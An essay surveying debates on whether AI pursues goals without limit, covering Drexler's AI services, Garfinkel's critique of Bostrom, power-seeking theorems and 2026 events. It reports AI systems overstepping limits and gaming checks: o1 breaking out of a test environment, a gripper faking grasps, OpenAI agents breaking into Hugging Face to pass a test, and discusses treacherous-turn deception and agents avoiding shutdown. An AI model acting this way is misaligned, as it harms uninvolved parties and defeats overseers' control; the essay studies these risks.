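Shah suggested splitting a long task into two bounded jobs, with a planner that thinks for an hour and an executor that carries out the next step. Wei Dai asked why a planner told to cure cancer wouldn't produce a plan that involved human extinction and deceiving anyone who might stop it. Shah conceded that he had been wrong to rule this out. The power-seeking would be "one level up", in the plan instead of the planner. He still thought this was easier to deal with, partly because people could inspect the plan, but Wei Dai was imagining a builder in a hurry who had removed that inspection.

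Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a task to give to software. That seems right, and it matters for infrastructure profusion because a planner limited to an hour could still produce a plan that uses much of the world's resources.

### What could still go wrong

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) describes dangers that don't require an AI that seeks more resources, and that remain even if AI services never turn into agents. Criminals or hostile armies could misuse the services, companies could build irresistibly addictive products, and an ordinary bug could crash a plane. Alexander also cites a concern from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that AI will be better at raising clicks or profits than at vaguer aims such as giving users something of real value.

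Alexander notes that Drexler expects somebody to build a dangerous agent eventually. Drexler hopes that by then people will have superhuman services to help detect and contain it. Wei Dai doubted that there would be time to prepare, since someone could connect the services into an agent as soon as they existed. Drexler thought general-purpose agents would need further conceptual breakthroughs, but Wei Dai saw no reason to expect this. Alexander couldn't decide whether services or agents were more likely.

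### Services and agents in 2026

Companies now sell general-purpose models as services, and these models speed up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI evaluator METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This is much like the feedback loop Drexler described, in which AI helps people build better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the size of the effect is hard for outsiders to check.

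Drexler also expected that research would still need human insight, and so far it has. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

But companies also run these models as agents, alone or in large teams, on jobs that used to take people days. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the horizons of leading models doubled every four months. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer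 tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Everyday work may also be harder than the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that horizons at an 80% success rate extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times Google's.

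Even on the lower figures, companies clearly want AI that can carry out a job by itself, as Gwern predicted. But a long software task still has an end, and completing it doesn't show that the model would keep gathering resources afterwards. A model may still overstep its intended limits to finish such a task. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The site contends that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven.

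In 2023, Drexler thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, and he knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent was worth more than an equally capable system of task-focused agents. He also wrote that language models had made general agents easier to create than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. A language model could easily act as a dangerous agent, regardless of what the axioms of rationality require. Developers now build both services and agents from the same models, which counts against his hope that services would arrive well before agents and give people time to prepare.

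## Whether trained systems pursue goals without limit

If companies are going to build agents anyway, the goals that training gives those agents matter a great deal. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed this in a podcast interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had drawn him into the field, and he had at first found its central argument convincing. By 2020 he thought the argument had serious gaps, partly because Bostrom had written so little about machine learning, in which developers shape a system's behaviour through feedback instead of writing rules for it.

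### The brain in a box

Garfinkel thinks the classic arguments assume that AI will develop in a particular way. For years it consists of narrow tools that hardly change the world. Then, within a month or even a day, somebody has a single system about as capable as a person at almost everything. He calls this the "brain in a box" scenario, borrowing Yudkowsky's phrase. Defenders of the arguments have written a lot about whether such a system would quickly make itself far more intelligent, but much less about why it would appear so suddenly.

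He finds it easier to imagine AI taking over more tasks each year while individual systems slowly become more general and independent. In this picture, by the time one system can do everything a person can, it will be much better than people at most things and will share the world with many other capable systems. He also takes seriously Drexler's suggestion that specialized services will do most of the work.

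If progress is gradual, an AI that would dismantle the planet for paperclips should come after many weaker ones that overreach in smaller ways. Developers could learn from those failures and use the intermediate systems to help check later ones. Garfinkel's example of a small failure is a simulated robotic gripper that was supposed to learn to grasp an object, but instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

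The usual reply is that a clever AI would hide its real aims until nobody could stop it, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". Garfinkel answers that some earlier attempts at deception would fail. If AI systems try to deceive people a thousand times and succeed 90% of the time, people still catch them a hundred times. He points out that children lie a lot even though they often get caught. This is reassuring if there are many systems and several years in which to catch them, but less so if one generation of AI is too clumsy to try deception and the next is good enough to succeed. Garfinkel agrees that his reassurances weaken as progress becomes more abrupt.

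In a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel added that the classic picture of self-improvement doesn't fit machine learning. In that picture, an AI repeatedly rewrites its own code, getting better at it each time, all within a day or so. But a modern system gets most of its ability from large amounts of data and computing power applied over a long period, so changing its code doesn't make it instantly more capable. This is a good objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion that takes a day, but not to one that takes a year.

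### The dust-minimizing robot

In Bostrom's examples, an AI that is already superintelligent has a badly chosen goal. Yudkowsky similarly asks how one could get a superintelligence to put a strawberry on a plate without destroying the world. Garfinkel thinks this separates goals from abilities, which usually develop together. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature and cuts off the current, which makes the device act as if it wants a steady temperature and lets it keep one. A system trained by reinforcement learning starts out behaving more or less at random, and the rewards give it something like a goal as they make it competent.

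His main example is a robot that learns to clean houses in a simulation. Suppose its developers give it a higher reward the less dust there is:

reward = −(amount of dust left in the house)

This is the paperclip maximizer with dust in place of paperclips. The formula gives no weight to the furniture, so the robot throws away dusty valuables and rips open cushions for the dust inside. But nobody would sell such a robot. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online discussion after the interview, Garfinkel says its developers would notice the mistake long before it learned to take over the world, and probably before it learned to use a door knob.

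To make a cleaning robot that anyone wants, developers would have to find a better way to tell it what people care about, such as having people rate its behaviour or letting it watch someone clean. Garfinkel concludes that research on giving AI the right goals is often needed to make AI useful at all. He therefore rejects the view that capabilities advance independently of this research while safety researchers race to meet a deadline.

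He makes a similar point about literal-minded machines, arguing that an AI trained on examples of people responding to requests will learn what those requests ordinarily mean. A person asked to maximize a factory's paperclip output doesn't take the planet apart to do it. This supports the commenter who wanted to ask an AI for only ten paperclips, since developers now give models tasks in ordinary language.

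Feedback can also teach a system when to stop. If the owner gives the robot a bad rating for scrubbing a clean floor all night, the rating works like the penalty for each recount in the paperclip calculation. However, the owner can only penalize what they notice, and Garfinkel admits that this is a problem for harder jobs, such as planning a city, where faults may take decades to show. He worries about an "unhappy valley", in which training methods can produce a planner that seems sensible but not one that is.

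A participant in the online discussion pointed out that developers could not create in training any situation like being the most powerful agent on Earth. This objection seems to deserve more weight than Garfinkel gives it, because a robot that has never been able to seize a power station has never been rated badly for doing so. Garfinkel replied that two things would have to go wrong, and he doubts that either would. A promising method of teaching human preferences would have to produce a system willing to commit mass murder, and people would have to miss every sign of the problem over years of training many different systems.

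Someone else argued that if goals and abilities do develop together, this could be bad, because developers might know exactly what goals they wanted an AI to have and still be able to build only AIs with other goals. Garfinkel answered that nobody sane would then want to build one. The exceptions would be a state that wants a doomsday weapon or a group that wants to end the world, and he thinks a disaster from either is unlikely. He also conceded that goals and abilities can be separated to some extent, since a single minus sign in Deep Blue's code might have made the chess computer quite good at losing.

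### Counting possible goals

The instrumental convergence thesis is about most possible goals. Garfinkel doesn't dispute the thesis, but he thinks people are too quick to conclude that the AIs we build will behave as most possible AIs would.

To predict a technology, one has to look at how people will select its design as well as at how many designs are possible. If an airliner has a hundred windows, each either open or shut, only one of about 10³⁰ combinations has them all shut, yet manufacturers choose that one. Similarly, most possible preferences about the matter in a room would require tearing up everything in it, because there are far more ways to arrange scraps of paper than to leave a sheet whole. Hardly anyone has such preferences, because evolution didn't pick human preferences at random.

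The AI researcher Alex Turner and several colleagues, including Shah, have proved theorems that put the counting on a mathematical footing. They show that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep one's options open, which often means avoiding being switched off. A small example gives the idea. Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off or stay on, and if it stays on, it can choose any one of three other endings, A, B or C. Give the four endings four different rewards. There are 24 ways to do this:

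| Ending with the highest reward | Number of ways | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 6 | Let itself be switched off |
| A | 6 | Stay on |
| B | 6 | Stay on |
| C | 6 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in 18 of the 24 cases, or 75%. With a million other endings instead of three, it is best in all but about one case in a million.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind do not show that AI would try to disempower humanity. In the example, the agent that stays on keeps its options open but takes nothing from anyone. The calculation also assumes that the agent already maximizes its reward, which is part of what the critics dispute. And it treats all 24 assignments of rewards as equally likely, although developers do not choose rewards at random.

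In his interview with Hear This Idea, Garfinkel gave an example that fits the theorems closely. Suppose someone trains a toy train to stop just before a fork in the track, penalizing it for stopping too early or too late, and then adds a million more forks further along, with branches leading to Antarctica and into space. Nearly all the preferences the train could have about its journey now involve going past the first fork, but training it to stop there is no harder than before.

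The trainer in this example can see exactly where the train stops. The number of goals that fit the training may matter more when several of them would produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worry about this possibility, which they discuss under the name "mesa-optimization". They compare it to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who use contraception. In 2020 Garfinkel said he didn't properly understand the argument, and that training in a wider range of situations might solve the problem. Even if it doesn't, the count would be a good guide only if training were about equally likely to produce each goal.

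Another argument for expecting power-seeking AI does not rely on counting. The participant who raised the problem of training environments added that an AI forbidden to gather power has fewer ways of achieving its goal. If many groups are competing, the first to build an AI without that restriction could have a huge advantage. This is the sort of argument Garfinkel asks for, because it is about what people will select. But it depends on developers wanting an AI that gathers power, or failing to notice that they have one. Customers also select against products that steal.

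### Over-applied or wrong

One critic answered Garfinkel's 158-minute interview with 80 minutes of video. The critic mainly complained that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacks do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would improve. This is hard to settle because the interview contains few exact references. The critic also thought Garfinkel had dodged Lempel's question about why narrow AI that was very good at programming AI wouldn't quickly lead to general AI. Garfinkel had answered that applied science involves many different tasks, which won't all be automated in the same year. This fairly describes science in general, but AI research could still be easier to automate than most of it.

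A commenter in the follow-up discussion defended the classic arguments in a different way, saying they were right in the abstract but had been applied too directly to the real world. The commenter accepted that an intelligent system can have almost any goal and that most goals give it reason to seek resources. In the commenter's view, any argument that AI is dangerous will need these claims, along with others about how people actually build AI, and the early writers mistook a rough sketch of that argument for the whole.

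Garfinkel accepted much of this, saying that both claims were correct as usually stated but "not nearly sufficient" to show that the risk is high. He was more critical of the claim about sudden progress. If AI doesn't improve abruptly and in one place, the classic arguments have a false premise, not just a missing step. He also saw some merit in the basic intuition that it would be bad to build AI more powerful than we are with goals that differ from ours, and that small but important differences might be hard to rule out.

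Both sides think the argument needs more premises, so their disagreement is narrower than it looks. For infrastructure profusion, the argument also needs to show that training will produce an agent with no limit on its effort, and neither side claims to have shown that.

### How worried Garfinkel remains

In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel compared himself to someone who finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true, and someone may yet repair the proof. He never concluded that AI is safe, and he continued to support more work on AI safety. He observed that the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had cost more to make and market than had ever been spent on long-term AI safety and governance research, and he thought the field deserved "at least five Boss Babies" of funding. But he didn't want people to abandon good work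 on other problems because of arguments this incomplete.

In the 2020 discussion, he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1% and 1%. By 2023, when he was acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, he put the chance of the same sort of catastrophe by 2100 in the low to mid single digits. He stressed that he had no solid method for arriving at a number. He considered some other harms more likely, such as damage to democracy once human labour loses its value. But he still thought unsafe AI should be the top priority for people concerned with the long term, because it was easier to see what they could do about it.

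Garfinkel had also come to see evolution as evidence for both sides. Evolution sometimes rewarded killing, yet most people strongly dislike it, and would refuse to kill a chimpanzee with their bare hands for $10 even if nobody would ever know. An AI penalized for every violent act in training might dislike violence even more, and so leave people alone even when harming them would get it more resources. But some people have no such aversion, and others have goals that nobody could have predicted from evolution, such as protecting digital minds in distant galaxies billions of years from now. Garfinkel thought it would be strange to feel calm about creating very capable agents by a process we understand so poorly.

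### The Riemann hypothesis without the solar system

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that Bostrom's imaginary AI rebuilt the solar system to solve. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided Claude to a promising combination of two ideas, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Alpöge and Claude also wrote the proof in a form that the program Lean can check, and the community that maintains Lean has confirmed that it is correct.

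Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, takes this as evidence that AI can do superhuman research without broad ambitions in the world. Claude could work unsupervised on someone's computer for weeks. It could have said the problem was too hard, and Snider doubts Alpöge would have known better, or it could have tried to break into a university's computers to look for somebody else's solution. It did neither, and the outcome was a PDF that Alpöge posted.

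This counts against the view that any system intelligent enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis will also want ever more hardware. It also fits Garfinkel's objection to counting imaginable agents. Most imaginable agents that care only about the hypothesis might want the solar system's resources, but the people who wanted a proof used a general-purpose model that other people had trained to be helpful.

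Bostrom's defenders can reply that his AI had a decisive strategic advantage and Claude didn't. Suppose an unbounded maximizer values only the proof and has a 60% chance of finding it by ordinary work. With a stolen data centre it would be certain to find the proof, but it has a 0.1% chance of getting away with the theft, and its owners will switch it off if they catch it. Stealing has an expected utility of 0.001 and working has one of 0.6, so the maximizer chooses to work. Good behaviour from an AI that would probably fail at theft is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it were sure of success. One commenter on Snider's post suspects that present alignment methods will fail the first time a superintelligence really wants them to, but calls this an intuition, not an argument.

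Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws the opposite conclusion to Snider. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything whose results are easy to test, including making better AI. He compares the news to a company's announcement that it has a large stock of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade but shows that the process works. If he is right, the more powerful systems that Bostrom had in mind may be close.

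The timing is also awkward for Garfinkel, who said in 2020 that gradual progress lets people extrapolate, whereas a brain in a box would be hard to see coming, much like the proof of a theorem. AI has improved in many systems at once, as he expected. Yet in July forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected it around 2035. Steady progress in the underlying technology evidently doesn't guarantee much warning of what it will be able to do.

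### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents pursuing a narrow goal in a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A limited goal, far smaller than filling the universe with paperclips, was enough to lead them to do something extreme to people who had no part in the test. This is roughly what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

But an agent doesn't have to be an unbounded maximizer to break in. Imagine a satisficer that accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of passing a test. If honest work gives it a 40% chance and a break-in gives it 97%, it will choose the break-in and stop once it has passed. An unbounded maximizer would carry on after passing, perhaps by taking over more computers to protect its result. The break-in is evidence about how far the agents would go to reach a goal, but it doesn't show whether they would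 have kept going once they had reached it.

A stopping rule would therefore not have protected Hugging Face. The agents lacked a strong enough aversion to breaking in, or a barrier they could not get past. This problem is more immediate than infrastructure profusion, and it can arise even in a system that seeks only a passing score.

Garfinkel had predicted that failures like this would come before any catastrophic ones and give developers a chance to learn. To some extent they did learn. Snider mentions security procedures that followed the incident, and expects they would have stopped Claude if it had tried to break into a mathematics department. Garfinkel also hoped that developers would not continue developing systems that repeatedly failed in alarming ways. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four months after the break-in, so the industry had evidently not slowed down much.
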